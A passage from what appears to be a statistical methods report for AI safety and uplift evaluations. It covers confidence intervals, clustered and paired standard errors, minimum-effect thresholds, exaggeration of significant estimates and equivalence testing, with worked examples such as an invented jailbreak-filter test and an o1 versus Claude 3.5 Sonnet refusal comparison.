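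*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives the most detailed recent guidance on small evaluations. Arawjo simulated tests of 15 to 100 items and built the recommendations into a software package, evalstats, which chooses a method automatically. For a single yes-or-no rate, it uses the Wilson interval. It reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it would report none for a trial with 10 people per group. Arawjo also warns against using the bootstrap for fewer than 100 items, though many evaluation tools offer it as standard. The simulations of comparisons covered tests in which both conditions use the same items. Arawjo has not yet validated the package's intervals for two separate groups of people, which is the design of most uplift trials.

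### Repeated runs and related questions

All these methods assume that results are independent. More data does not always mean more independent results, and treating related results as independent can make an interval several times too narrow.

Repeated runs are the clearest case of results that are not independent. If evaluators run a model ten times on each of 10 pathogens in a DNA-screening test, they have 100 results but still only 10 pathogens. Pooling all 100 results would treat them as independent, so Miller recommends averaging the runs for each question and computing the standard error across those averages. Extra runs still make smaller effects detectable, but the choice of questions limits how much. In one of his examples, with 198 questions put to two models, going from one run to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points, and further runs could not lower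 it below about 6.6.

Treating related trials as independent can make confidence intervals much too narrow. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how language models reason about opponents in games, many trials shared the same game and prompt. The researchers computed Wilson intervals as if the trials were independent, then computed a second set by resampling whole groups of related trials. The second set was typically 4.1 times as wide for results on individual models and 7.6 times as wide for the pooled result.

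Different questions can also be related, as when several concern the same passage of text or several attacks come from the same template. Miller gave an early account of this problem for language models in 2024. His remedy, the clustered standard error, adds a term for how far the scores within each group rise and fall together:

SE(clustered) = √[ SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) ]

Here s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions i and j in the same group. The added term is close to zero if the scores within a group are uncorrelated, and if they are identical, the whole group counts as a single question. On results from Anthropic models, the clustered standard error was 1.10 times the ordinary one for RACE-H, a set of school reading questions; 1.88 times for MGSM, in which each mathematics question appears in ten languages; and 3.05 times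 for DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage.

When planning a test, evaluators can use a shorter formula called the design effect. If each group contains m questions and scores within a group have correlation ρ (rho), the variance is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Consider an invented red-teaming test with 100 attacks on a model without a new filter and 100 different attacks on the same model with it. The attacks succeed 40% of the time without the filter and 20% of the time with it. If all the attacks are independent, the standard error of the 20-point difference is 6.3 points. The interval runs from about 8 to 32, and the rule says the filter works. Now suppose that each set of 100 consists of 10 templates with 10 variants each. The verdict then depends on ρ:

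| ρ | Design effect | Standard error | 95% interval | Independent attacks each set is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 6.3 points | +8 to +32 | 100 |
| 0.037 | 1.3 | 7.3 | +6 to +34 | 75 |
| 0.28 | 3.5 | 11.9 | −3 to +43 | 28 |
| 0.74 | 7.7 | 17.5 | −14 to +54 | 13 |

The three positive values of ρ are realistic. Miller's ratio of 1.88 for MGSM implies about 0.28. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) reports the other two, a correlation of 0.037 between programming tasks from the same software project and 0.74 between mathematics problems made from the same template. In the invented test, the interval starts to include zero once ρ passes about 0.18. Variants of one jailbreak template are probably more like the mathematics problems than the programming tasks, but evaluators would have to measure their correlation to know.

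Qiu also found that scores on 100 mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. The ordinary 95% interval was about the same width in both cases, so its coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

Clustered standard errors are less reliable when there are few groups, because a handful of templates gives a poor estimate of how much templates vary. When Qiu redrew whole templates to build the interval, coverage with 10 templates rose only to 85%. Widening the ordinary interval by a design effect estimated from other questions brought coverage to 93–98%. The intervals in the table are probably still somewhat too narrow, because they use the 1.96 multiplier with only 10 templates in each condition. Anglin likewise found that evaluators have to adjust both the effective sample size and the multiplier. The better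 solution is to write more templates and fewer variants of each.

### Using the same items in both conditions

Related results can also help. When both conditions use the same questions, each question's difficulty cancels out of the difference between the scores. Miller gives the standard error of that difference as

SE(paired) = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B )

where r is the correlation between the two sets of scores. With equal standard errors and an r of 0.5, pairing halves the variance, which is worth as much as doubling the number of questions.

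Suppose the figures from the invented trial came from an automated test in which a model receives the same 50 requests with and without a cue. It gives harmful answers to 10 requests without the cue and 18 with it. If 9 requests draw a harmful answer in both conditions, then 9 do so only with the cue and 1 only without it. The standard error of the difference is √(10 − 8²/50)/50, or 5.9 percentage points, where 10 is the number of requests on which the conditions differ and 8 is the net change. The interval runs from about +4 to +28 points and excludes zero, although the two rates are the same as before.

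Pairing can also widen the interval. If 18 requests draw a harmful answer only with the cue, 10 only without it, and none in both conditions, the standard error is 10.3 points, compared with 8.8 for separate groups. The interval then runs from about −4 to +36.

For small paired tests with yes-or-no results, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one imaginary request to each of the two groups where the conditions disagree. In the first example, the interval runs from +3 to +28 points. In Arawjo's simulations, it had better worst-case coverage and better control of false alarms than Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method for paired data. None of the bootstrap methods reached 95% coverage on such data, even with 100 items.

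### o1 against Claude 3.5 Sonnet

A published comparison of two models shows how these choices affect a real claim. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI had reported that reasoning models such as o1 both comply with fewer harmful requests and refuse fewer harmless ones than earlier models. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) asked whether results on public datasets alone could support that claim, using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the comparison model. They estimated the number of correct responses by counting pixels in a published figure, so the counts are approximate.

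XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts that can sound dangerous, such as a question about how to stab a balloon. StrongREJECT contains 313 harmful requests, which the models should refuse. The simple intervals for the differences are:

| Dataset | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 232 of 250 (92.8%) | 222 of 250 (88.8%) | 4.0 points | −1.1 to +9.1 |
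| StrongREJECT | 274 of 313 (87.5%) | 247 of 313 (78.9%) | 8.6 points | +2.8 to +14.4 |

Newcombe's method changes the XSTest interval by only about a tenth of a point, as expected with 250 prompts. The intervals agree with the significance tests that Beyer and colleagues ran, which gave p-values of about 0.12 for XSTest and 0.004 for StrongREJECT. They conclude that these two datasets do not establish an improvement on both counts, but that the original finding remains sound because Guan and colleagues also tested the models on larger internal datasets.

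The XSTest result is less settled than the p-value of 0.12 suggests, because the test treated the two models' results as independent samples even though both models answered the same prompts. On the estimated counts, o1 made 18 errors and Sonnet made 28. If at least 10 of o1's errors were on prompts that Sonnet also got wrong, the simple paired interval would just exclude zero. That much overlap is plausible, since some prompts are more misleading than others, but others can check it only if evaluators publish results for each prompt as well as the totals.

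The StrongREJECT result has a different weakness, which is that its counts came from an automated judge. Guan and colleagues also had people grade responses, and by those grades o1 was correct 92% of the time and Sonnet 90%. The interval for that 2-point difference runs from about −2.5 to +6.5, and Beyer and colleagues calculate a p-value of 0.38. The judge scored Sonnet 11 points lower than people did, and o1 less than 5 points lower. Because these errors were unequal, they did not cancel out, and they accounted for most of the apparent difference between the models.

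A confidence interval accounts for chance in the choice of prompts, but not for a judge that is harsher on one model than on the other. More prompts would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. For this reason, Arawjo warns against running significance tests directly on model-judge scores, even when the judge agrees well with people. In simulations with five-point ratings, the risk of false alarms was highest when several standard measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90, a range often described as "almost perfect". For yes-or-no labels, closer agreement lowered the risk but did not eliminate it.

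Arawjo recommends a correction called prediction-powered inference, which combines the judge's scores with human grades for a smaller random sample of the items. The gap between the human grades and the judge's scores on that sample gives an estimate of the judge's error in each condition. The method then adjusts the effect estimate and widens the interval to allow for uncertainty about that error. In evalstats, it requires at least 50 items scored by the judge and 15 graded by people.

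## How the two rules behave as the sample grows

Both rules compare the estimate with a cut-off, which is δ under the threshold rule and 1.96 standard errors under the interval rule. Senn (2025), in *Relevant significance?*, plots both cut-offs with the standard error on the horizontal axis and the estimate on the vertical axis. The minimum, δ, is a horizontal line, and the limit of statistical significance is a diagonal with a slope of 1.96. A larger sample reduces the standard error, which moves a study to the left, where the diagonal is lower and the horizontal line is at the same height.

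If half the people in each group succeed, the standard error of the difference between two groups of n people is √(0.5/n). The interval rule's cut-off is then about 28 percentage points with 25 people per group, 20 with 50, 14 with 100, 10 with 200 and 7 with 400. A 10-point minimum doesn't change with sample size, so it is the less strict rule below about 200 people per group and the stricter one above that.

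### The crossover sample size

The two cut-offs are equal when δ = 1.96 SE. If both groups succeed at the base rate p, the standard error is √(2p(1 − p)/n), and solving for n gives the crossover sample size per group:

n* = 1.96² × 2p(1 − p)/δ²

For a 10-point minimum and a base rate of 50%, this is 3.84 × 0.5/0.01, or about 192. At a base rate of 10% it is only about 70, because success rates near zero vary less from study to study.

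| Base rate | δ = 5 points | δ = 10 points | δ = 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 768 | 192 | 48 |
| 20% | 492 | 123 | 31 |
| 10% | 277 | 69 | 17 |

Below n*, the threshold rule is more lenient than the interval rule, so an estimate can be at least δ even though its confidence interval includes zero. We call this a threshold-only result. In the invented trial, with 50 people per group, the estimate of 16 points was above the minimum of 10 but below the interval cut-off of about 17. Above n*, the threshold rule is stricter, and threshold-only results cannot occur because any estimate of at least δ is also more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The rules then disagree only when an estimate is statistically significant but smaller than δ.

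The formula is approximate because it uses the variance at the base rate for both groups. This hardly matters at a base rate of 50%, but at low base rates a 10-point rise makes the model group's results noticeably more variable. For 10% against 20%, using each group's own rate raises the crossover sample size from about 70 to 96, so threshold-only results remain possible up to 96.

Anything that changes the standard error moves the crossover. At a 50% base rate, the crossover falls from 192 to 96 when both conditions use the same items and the scores have a correlation of 0.5. When attacks come from a few templates, the crossover grows in proportion to the design effect, so a design effect of 3.5 raises it from 192 to about 670. A one-sided test at the 5% level also lowers the crossover, to about 135, because it replaces 1.96 with 1.645.

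Many evaluations are smaller than this. Among the specialised test sets that Bowyer and colleagues list, one has 15 mathematics problems, another has 75 machine-learning competitions, and a third averages 55 examples per task. With a 10-point minimum and success rates near 50%, all three would be below the crossover even with a correlation of 0.5.

How the two rules compare can differ between outcomes in the same study. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the interval rule's cut-off was about 15 points on the cell-culture task. On the core sequence, which few people completed, it was about 7.5 points at the observed rates and would have been close to 10 if the model group had done 10 points better than the internet group. With a 10-point minimum, the two rules would therefore have nearly the same cut-off on the core sequence, but the interval rule would be much stricter on cell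 culture.

Drug developers use the same calculation to choose a sample size. Roychoudhury, Scheuer and Neuenschwander (2019), in *Beyond p-values*, treat the crossover as the smallest sample a trial should have, so that an estimate equal to the clinical minimum is always statistically significant. In one of their cancer examples, the minimum is an estimated 20% reduction in the rate of disease progression, so the trial needs at least 309 events (patients whose disease progresses or who die). A conventional trial with 90% power to detect a true 25% reduction needs 508 events. At that size, an estimated reduction of 16% is already significant, although it is below the clinical minimum.

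At the crossover n*, an effect of exactly δ is 1.96 standard errors from zero, so its estimate is equally likely to fall on either side of the interval rule's cut-off. This means the interval rule has 50% power to detect such an effect at n*, and less in smaller studies. A threshold-only result can therefore arise only in a study where the interval rule would miss an effect of exactly δ at least half the time.

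Raising that power to the usual 80% requires a sample about twice n*, or roughly 390 people per group at a 50% base rate. At that size, the threshold rule is the stricter of the two. Senn warns that if researchers plan a trial for 80% power at a certain difference and then also require the estimate to reach that difference, their chance of success falls to 50% when the true effect is exactly that size.

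He separates the difference researchers "should not like to miss", which should determine the sample size, from the smaller difference they "should be happy to find", which is a reasonable minimum for the estimate. If the minimum is 0.7 times the larger difference, the two cut-offs coincide at the planned standard error, since 1.96/2.8 = 0.7. A team that wants to avoid missing a 14-point rise could plan for 80% power at 14 points and set a minimum of about 10, which would require about 200 people per group, again at a 50% base rate.

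### Error rates on either side of the crossover

The next table shows the probability of calling an effect real in the harmful direction. It uses a base rate of 50% and a 10-point minimum, which put the crossover at n = 192. The probabilities are calculated using the normal approximation, with the standard error held at √(0.5/n).

| True effect | Rule | n = 25 | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 | n = 400 |
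|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points (false alarms) | Threshold | 24% | 16% | 8% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 0 points (false alarms) | Interval | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 10 points | Threshold | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 points | Interval | 11% | 17% | 29% | 52% | 81% |
| 20 points | Threshold | 76% | 84% | 92% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 20 points | Interval | 29% | 52% | 81% | 98% | over 99.9% |

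With 25 people per group, neither rule does well. Under the threshold rule, nearly a quarter of harmless models would trigger a false alarm. Under the interval rule, evaluators would miss a 20-point effect, twice the minimum, in about 7 trials out of 10. With 200 per group, the cut-off is 10 points under the threshold rule and 9.8 under the interval rule, so the two give almost the same verdicts.

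Under the threshold rule with a 10-point minimum, a larger sample reduces both the false-alarm rate and the miss rate for a 20-point effect. The two rates are equal at every sample size because 10 is halfway between 0 and 20. Under the interval rule, a larger sample reduces only the miss rate, and the false-alarm rate stays at 2.5%. An evaluator with 400 people per group might prefer a lower false-alarm rate and could get it by choosing a higher confidence level, but few people adjust it to the sample size.

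The normal approximation slightly understates some of the threshold rule's false-alarm rates. With 50 people per group, success rates change in steps of 2 points, so the estimated effect can be exactly 10 points, which passes the threshold. The exact false-alarm rate is 18%, compared with 16% under the approximation.

In the row for a true 10-point effect, the threshold rule misses half of such effects even in very large studies. Roychoudhury and colleagues argue that the rule should behave this way. If δ is the point at which a different decision becomes justified, then a true effect of exactly δ gives no reason to prefer either decision, and a probability above or below 50% would favour one of them. A larger sample makes a call more likely for effects above δ and less likely for effects below it. Their argument holds only if δ really is a point of indifference. If evaluators would be seriously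 worried about overlooking a 10-point effect, then 10 points is what Senn calls the difference they would not like to miss, and they have set the cut-off too high.

Above the crossover, the rules differ most on effects that are real but smaller than δ. With 2,000 people per group, evaluators would call a true 5-point effect real 89% of the time under the interval rule and less than once in a thousand trials under the threshold rule. Calling that effect real is a mistake only if the purpose of the evaluation is to find effects of at least 10 points. *A Proposed Hybrid Effect Size Plus p-Value Criterion* (Dreher, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2021) reports simulations that show the same reversal between small and large studies across a wide range of conditions.

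### Ten people per group

With 10 people per group, the normal approximation is too rough, but there are few enough possible results to calculate their probabilities exactly. Each success adds 10 percentage points to a group's success rate, so a 10-point minimum is met if the model group has at least one more success than the other group.

Suppose that the model is useless and everyone has a 10% chance of success. The two groups then have equal numbers of successes in 31% of trials. The model group comes out ahead in half of the rest, or about 34% of all trials, and passes the minimum each time. The normal approximation would put this false-alarm rate at only 23%. Raising the minimum, δ, from 10 to 11 points would require a lead of two successes instead of one and cut the rate to 12%, so a small change to δ can greatly change the false-alarm rate in a trial this small.

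Fisher's exact test makes the interval rule very strict with only ten people in each group. If nobody succeeds without the model and four people succeed with it, the estimated effect is 40 percentage points. If the model had no effect, the probability that all four successes would fall in the model group is C(10,4)/C(20,4), or 210/4,845, which is about 4.3%. Here C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b people from a. A two-sided test also counts the equally likely case where all four successes fall in the other group, so the p-value is about 0.09 and the result is not significant. With five successes against none, the p-value falls to about 0.03.

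The choice of method again matters near the boundary. Newcombe's interval for 0 of 10 against 4 of 10 starts at about +4 points, so the result would count as real under an interval rule based on that method. Evaluators who choose the method after the results arrive could get either verdict.

| True success rates | Threshold rule, δ = 10 points | Fisher's two-sided test at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | 34% | under 0.1% |
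| 10% and 30% | 81% | 6% |
| 10% and 50% | 97% | 30% |

The table gives the probability of a call in the harmful direction. Fisher's test almost never produces a false alarm here, but in 7 out of 10 trials it would miss a model that raised novices' success rate from 10% to 50%. The threshold rule would catch that model almost every time, but it would also flag about a third of models that gave no help. At this sample size, only a call from Fisher's test is very informative. These probabilities don't apply directly to Anthropic's plan-drafting trial, which had groups of 8 to 10 but graded the plans on a scale, because a graded score carries more information per person than success or failure.

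### Estimates that pass a cut-off are too large on average

Over many repeated studies, the chance errors in the estimates average out to zero, but not among the studies that pass a cut-off, because an upward error helps an estimate pass. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, measure the resulting overestimate with the exaggeration ratio, the average size of the statistically significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect. With 80% power the ratio is only 1.12. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%.

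Their ratio concerns significance, but *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026), a paper on comparing two versions of a product, gives the same explanation for estimates above any cut-off c. The threshold rule therefore has the problem too. For a true effect θ and a rule that looks only at the harmful direction, the average estimate among those that pass is

θ + SE × φ(a)/(1 − Φ(a)), with a = (c − θ)/SE

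where φ(a) is the height of the standard normal curve at a, and 1 − Φ(a) is the share of the curve beyond it.

If the true effect is 5 points and each group has 25 people with a 50% base rate, the standard error is 14.1 points. Under the threshold rule, c is 10, so a is 0.35 and the fraction is 1.04. The passing estimates then average 5 + 14.1 × 1.04, or about 20 points. Under the interval rule, c is 27.7 and the fraction rises to 2.03, so the passing estimates average about 34 points, nearly seven times the true effect.

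| People per group | Pass the threshold rule | Their average estimate | Pass the interval rule | Their average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 36% | 19.6 points | 5% | 33.7 points |
| 50 | 31% | 16.4 | 7% | 24.0 |
| 100 | 24% | 14.2 | 11% | 17.2 |
| 200 | 16% | 12.6 | 17% | 12.5 |
| 400 | 8% | 11.6 | 29% | 9.2 |

The stricter rule, meaning the one with the higher cut-off, gives fewer false alarms, but it exaggerates small effects more when they pass, because they need more luck to reach the cut-off. The interval rule is stricter at sample sizes below the crossover, and the threshold rule is stricter above it. Under the interval rule, the exaggeration eventually disappears as the sample grows, because the cut-off falls towards zero. Under the threshold rule, a true effect of 5 points must be measured as at least twice its size to pass a 10-point minimum, however large the study, although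 in a very large study it hardly ever passes.

False alarms follow the same pattern. If the model has no effect and each group has 25 people, the estimates that pass average 18 points under the threshold rule and 33 points under the interval rule. False alarms are rare under the interval rule, which is stricter, but in a small trial they make a model with no effect look very dangerous.

The inflation matters most when someone uses the estimate in a further calculation. If 1,000 people attempt a task, a true 5-point effect adds 50 successes. An evaluator using the average passing estimate with 25 people per group would expect about 200 additional successes under the threshold rule and 340 under the interval rule. The inflated estimate can also make a weak study look well designed. An evaluator who calculated the study's power assuming a true effect of 34 points would get about two thirds,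 but its actual power to detect the 5-point effect was about 5%. Gelman and Carlin therefore insist that the assumed effect come from evidence outside the study.

Low power is common in other fields. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) reports a median power of 13% among the randomised trials it examined, which implies an exaggeration ratio of about 2.9. The ratio depends only on how many standard errors the true effect is from zero. In *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019), a design with 48 people per group has 40% power to detect an effect of 0.35 standard deviations, and the significant estimates average 1.58 times the true effect.

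Small automated tests have the same problem. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) calculates the exaggeration for comparisons of two models' accuracy on the same test set. The exaggeration grows as the test set or the true difference shrinks, and as the models agree on fewer items, because pairing then removes less of the noise.

Even with a large number of participants, a significant estimate can be badly wrong if the true effect is tiny. Gelman and Carlin reanalysed a study of 2,972 people that found the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a girl as their first child. The standard error was 3.3 points, so only differences above about 6.5 points could be significant. Earlier research suggested that any true difference was well under 1 point. Even if it were a full point, significant estimates would be about eight times too large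 on average, and 19% of them would be in the wrong direction.

Small safety trials can also get the direction of an effect wrong. If the true effect is a 5-point rise and each group has 25 people, about 16% of statistically significant estimates would show a fall. An evaluator could then conclude that a model makes novices less successful when it slightly helps them.

When a high estimate prompts a retest, developers can expect measured risk to fall by the amount of the exaggeration, on average, if the true effect hasn't changed. Suppose that a model with a true 5-point effect fails a 10-point limit in a trial with 25 people per group, and the developer adds a filter that does nothing. On average, the first estimate is about 20 points and the second is 5, so the filter seems to have removed 15 points of risk, and 64% of retests would be below the limit. If the developer had retested only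 after a significant result, the apparent reduction would average about 29 points. To avoid this, evaluators can test the old and new versions side by side on fresh participants and leave the first estimate out of the comparison.

Statisticians disagree about whether researchers should report exaggeration ratios. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, a reply to Gelman and Carlin, argues that these ratios do little to help researchers design studies or interpret results. It recommends reporting either the critical effect size (the smallest estimate that would be significant) or an estimate adjusted for the bias. The critical effect size is the interval rule's cut-off, which is 28 points with 25 people per group. Calculating it requires no guess about the true effect, whereas the exaggeration ratio does, so a sceptic can make any significant result look inflated by guessing low. But the critical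 effect size alone doesn't show how misleading the estimates that pass the cut-off are likely to be. Evaluators can report it alongside the exaggeration ratios for several plausible true effects, which they can calculate with *retrodesign*, a free R package on CRAN.

Another remedy is shrinkage, which reduces each estimate towards zero, by a larger proportion when the estimate is noisier. In a simple version, evaluators assume that true effects in comparable studies follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation τ, and multiply each estimate by τ²/(τ² + SE²). If τ is 10 points, the multiplier is one third with 25 people per group and 0.8 with 200. In the smaller trial, shrinkage would lower the average passing estimate from 20 to about 7 points under the threshold rule and from 34 to about 11 under the interval rule, much closer to the true effect of 5 points.

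How well the correction works depends on the assumed distribution. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* warns that a poorly chosen distribution can leave most of the exaggeration in place, or increase it if the distribution assumes effects that are too large. Safety evaluators can also overcorrect. If they base τ on older models that gave people little help, the correction may remove most of a real jump in a new model's capability.

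## Rules that use both the minimum and the interval

Evaluators can combine a minimum effect and a confidence interval in three ways. Under the both-conditions rule, an effect counts as real only if it passes both the threshold rule and the interval rule. Under the either-condition rule, it needs to pass only one. The minimum-effect test is the strictest because the whole confidence interval has to lie above δ, but an effect that passes it is probably both real and large enough to matter.

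Each rule comes down to a single cut-off for the estimate. With a 10-point minimum and success rates near 50%, the cut-offs in percentage points are:

| Rule | Cut-off | 25 per group | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either condition | the lower of δ and 1.96 SE | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9.8 | 6.9 |
| Both conditions | the higher of δ and 1.96 SE | 27.7 | 19.6 | 13.9 | 10 | 10 |
| Minimum-effect test | δ + 1.96 SE | 37.7 | 29.6 | 23.9 | 19.8 | 16.9 |

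In the invented trial, with a standard error of 8.8 points, the cut-offs are 10 points for the either-condition rule, about 17 for the both-conditions rule and about 27 for the minimum-effect test. The estimate of 16 points exceeds only the first of these.

### Both conditions or either one

Under the both-conditions rule, an estimate has to reach the higher of the two cut-offs. The rule therefore gives the same results as the interval rule below the crossover sample size, about 192 people per group here, and the same results as the threshold rule above it. With 50 people per group, for example, an estimate has to be nearly 20 points to be significant, so adding a 10-point minimum to the interval rule changes nothing.

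Gupta and colleagues required both significance at the 5% level and a rise of at least 10% of the scoring scale. Which condition was harder to meet depended on how widely the scores varied. With 40 people per group, significance is harder to reach than the 10% rise if the standard deviation of the scores is more than about 23% of the scale.

The either-condition rule misses the fewest effects, but it has the weaknesses of both simple rules. In a small study, chance alone often produces a call, and in a very large one, a trivial effect is enough to produce one. The rule suits decisions where a false alarm does little harm, such as whether to collect more data. The next table gives the probability of a call under each rule, again with a 10-point minimum and rates near 50%.

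| People per group | True effect | Either condition | Both conditions | Minimum-effect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 points | 16% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 10 points | 50% | 17% | 2.5% |
| 50 | 20 points | 84% | 52% | 17% |
| 400 | 0 points | 2.5% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 400 | 10 points | 81% | 50% | 2.5% |
| 400 | 20 points | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 81% |

### Showing that an effect exceeds the minimum

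An estimate that meets both conditions is large and hard to attribute to chance, but the true effect may still be smaller than δ. In *JudgeSense*, for example, GLM-5.2's loss of 0.030 on factuality meets both conditions when δ is set to the researchers' minimum of 0.02. But its confidence interval starts at 0.004, so the data are compatible with a loss only a fifth as large as that minimum.

Larger samples don't fully solve this problem. With 400 people per group and a 10-point minimum, a true 9-point effect passes the both-conditions rule 39% of the time. In a study of any size, some effects just below δ pass almost half the time. Under the minimum-effect test, an effect of δ or less passes at most 2.5% of the time.

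The two rules can give different verdicts on the accuracy ratio of 4.16 (interval 2.63 to 6.87) that Zhang and colleagues found. If the minimum were a doubling of accuracy, the result would pass the minimum-effect test because the whole interval is above 2. If the minimum were a tripling, the result would fail that test but still pass the both-conditions rule.

The minimum-effect test needs much larger samples. For 80% power, the true effect has to be 2.8 standard errors above the value that the interval must exclude. Under the interval rule that value is zero, and under the minimum-effect test it is δ. The sample size per group is therefore

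n = 2.8² × 2p(1 − p)/(θ − δ)²

where p is the base rate and θ the true effect. For the interval rule, θ² replaces (θ − δ)². With a 10-point minimum and a base rate of 50%, the sample sizes are:

| True effect | Interval rule | Minimum-effect test |
|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 272 per group | 9,800 per group |
| 15 points | 174 | 1,568 |
| 20 points | 98 | 392 |
| 30 points | 44 | 98 |

A 20-point effect is half as far from the 10-point minimum as it is from zero, so showing that it exceeds the minimum takes four times as many people as showing that it exceeds zero. For effects close to the minimum, almost no trial with human participants could be large enough to pass the test.

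Evaluators who care about only one direction can use a one-sided version. Riesthuis and Cribbie explain that the lower end of a 90% interval, rather than a 95% interval, then has to lie above δ. This reduces the sample needed for a 20-point effect from 392 to about 309 per group, but raises the chance of passing an effect of exactly δ from 2.5% to 5%.

A study that uses this test has to be planned around an effect larger than δ, the smallest effect that matters, because an effect of exactly δ passes only 2.5% of the time at any sample size. Researchers often plan around δ itself. *Simulation-Based Power Analyses for the Smallest Effect Size of Interest*, a tutorial on planning such studies, cautions that a power analysis for the smallest effect of interest can lead to inconclusive results. Riesthuis and Cribbie reviewed psychology articles and found that many researchers had not accounted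 for the minimum-effect test in their power calculations.

### Equivalence and three-sided tests

An estimate that fails the minimum-effect test may come from a small effect or from a study too small to measure a large one. An equivalence test checks whether the effect is too small to matter, meaning that the data rule out effects of δ or more in either direction. The usual method runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against −δ and one against +δ. An effect passes both if its 90% confidence interval lies entirely between those limits. The method needs no correction for running two tests, because the effect has to pass both.

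*Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a textbook chapter, gives an example in which researchers want to show that tiring people by having them carry heavy boxes doesn't change their mood. With 15 people per group, mood differs by −0.32 points, and the p-value is 0.42. The researchers consider differences smaller than half a point unimportant, but the 90% interval runs from −0.99 to +0.35, so a fall of more than half a point remains possible. If 200 people per group gave the same averages and spreads, the interval would run from −0.498 to −0.142. The difference would then be statistically significant because the interval excludes zero, but too small to matter because the interval stays just within half a point of zero.

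A small study can't pass an equivalence test if its confidence interval is wider than the range it has to fit into. With a 10-point minimum and success rates near 50%, a study can't pass with fewer than about 135 people per group. Even if the true effect is zero, it needs about 430 per group to have an 80% chance of passing.

The test is easier to pass when success rates are near zero, so a pass can be misleading. For the core laboratory sequence in the trial by Hong and colleagues, the simple 90% interval runs from about −8 to +5 points, so the result passes with a 10-point minimum. But only 6.6% of the internet group completed the sequence, so a 10-point rise would have multiplied that rate by 2.5. With a 5-point minimum, the result would be undecided.

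In *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance* (2024), Isager and Fitzgerald combine the equivalence test with minimum-effect tests in both directions. The procedure has four possible verdicts, shown here with a 10-point minimum and invented results:

| Verdict | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below the range | 95% interval entirely below −δ | a fall from 50% to 25%, with 200 people per group |
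| Within the range | 90% interval entirely between −δ and +δ | a rise from 20% to 22%, with 10,000 requests per condition |
| Above the range | 95% interval entirely above δ | a rise from 50% to 75%, with 200 people per group |
| Undecided | anything else | a rise from 20% to 36%, with 50 people per group |

The "below" and "above" verdicts need the wider interval because an effect inside the range could be wrongly judged to be below or above it. Limiting the risk of this error to 2.5% on each side keeps the total at 5%. One passage of the tutorial gives each interval the other's algebraic formula, but the percentages printed beside the formulas are correct.

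Isager and Fitzgerald also warn against the common shortcut of treating an effect as large if it is statistically significant and fails the equivalence test. With a 10-point minimum, an interval from 1 to 15 points meets both requirements, although most of it is below 10. That result is undecided under three-sided testing.

Each verdict can lead to a different action. In one example, a company tests a sales tactic and treats a change of less than $10,000 a month per branch, in either direction, as unimportant. The company would ban the tactic if the effect is below that range, let branches decide if it is within the range, require the tactic if it is above the range, and collect more data if the result is undecided.

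Rice and Krakauer (2022), in *Three-Decision Methods*, argue that even an ordinary significance test is best understood as having three possible outcomes, in which the user decides that the effect is positive, decides that it is negative, or makes no decision. In their framework, a 5% test suits someone who considers getting the direction wrong 40 times as bad as making no decision. With that weighting, a test with less than 12% power does worse on average than ignoring the data. With 25 people per group and rates near 50%, the power to detect a 10-point effect is about 11%.

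### A simulation of 100,000 studies

Goodman, Spruill and Komaroff (2019) proposed the both-conditions rule for general use in *A proposed hybrid effect size plus p-value criterion: Empirical evidence supporting its use*. They compared it with other rules in 10,000 simulated studies. Dreher and colleagues wrote their own code and repeated the comparison with 100,000 studies.

Each simulated study tests whether the average of a population differs from 100. The computer draws four whole numbers at random, with every value in a range equally likely:

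| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| True average | 75 to 125 |
| Standard deviation | 4 to 60 |
| Sample size | 5 to 100 |
| Smallest difference that matters | 2 to 20 |

A study has a relevant effect if the true average differs from 100 by more than the minimum. A decision is correct if it calls a relevant effect or doesn't call an irrelevant one. The simulation therefore judges every rule against δ, not against zero, and counts a call as wrong if the effect is real but too small to matter. Dreher and colleagues divided the studies by nominal power, the power of a significance test to detect an effect exactly as large as the minimum. The rates of correct decisions were:

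| Relevant effect? | Nominal power | Interval rule | Threshold rule | Both conditions | Minimum-effect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | under 30% | 90.7% | 55.7% | 90.7% | 98.5% |
| No | 30% to 80% | 76.3% | 78.8% | 82.6% | 99.5% |
| No | 80% or more | 37.6% | 90.7% | 90.7% | 99.7% |
| Yes | under 30% | 56.3% | 88.0% | 56.3% | 38.7% |
| Yes | 30% to 80% | 85.5% | 86.8% | 83.0% | 42.9% |
| Yes | 80% or more | 99.4% | 92.4% | 92.4% | 62.6% |

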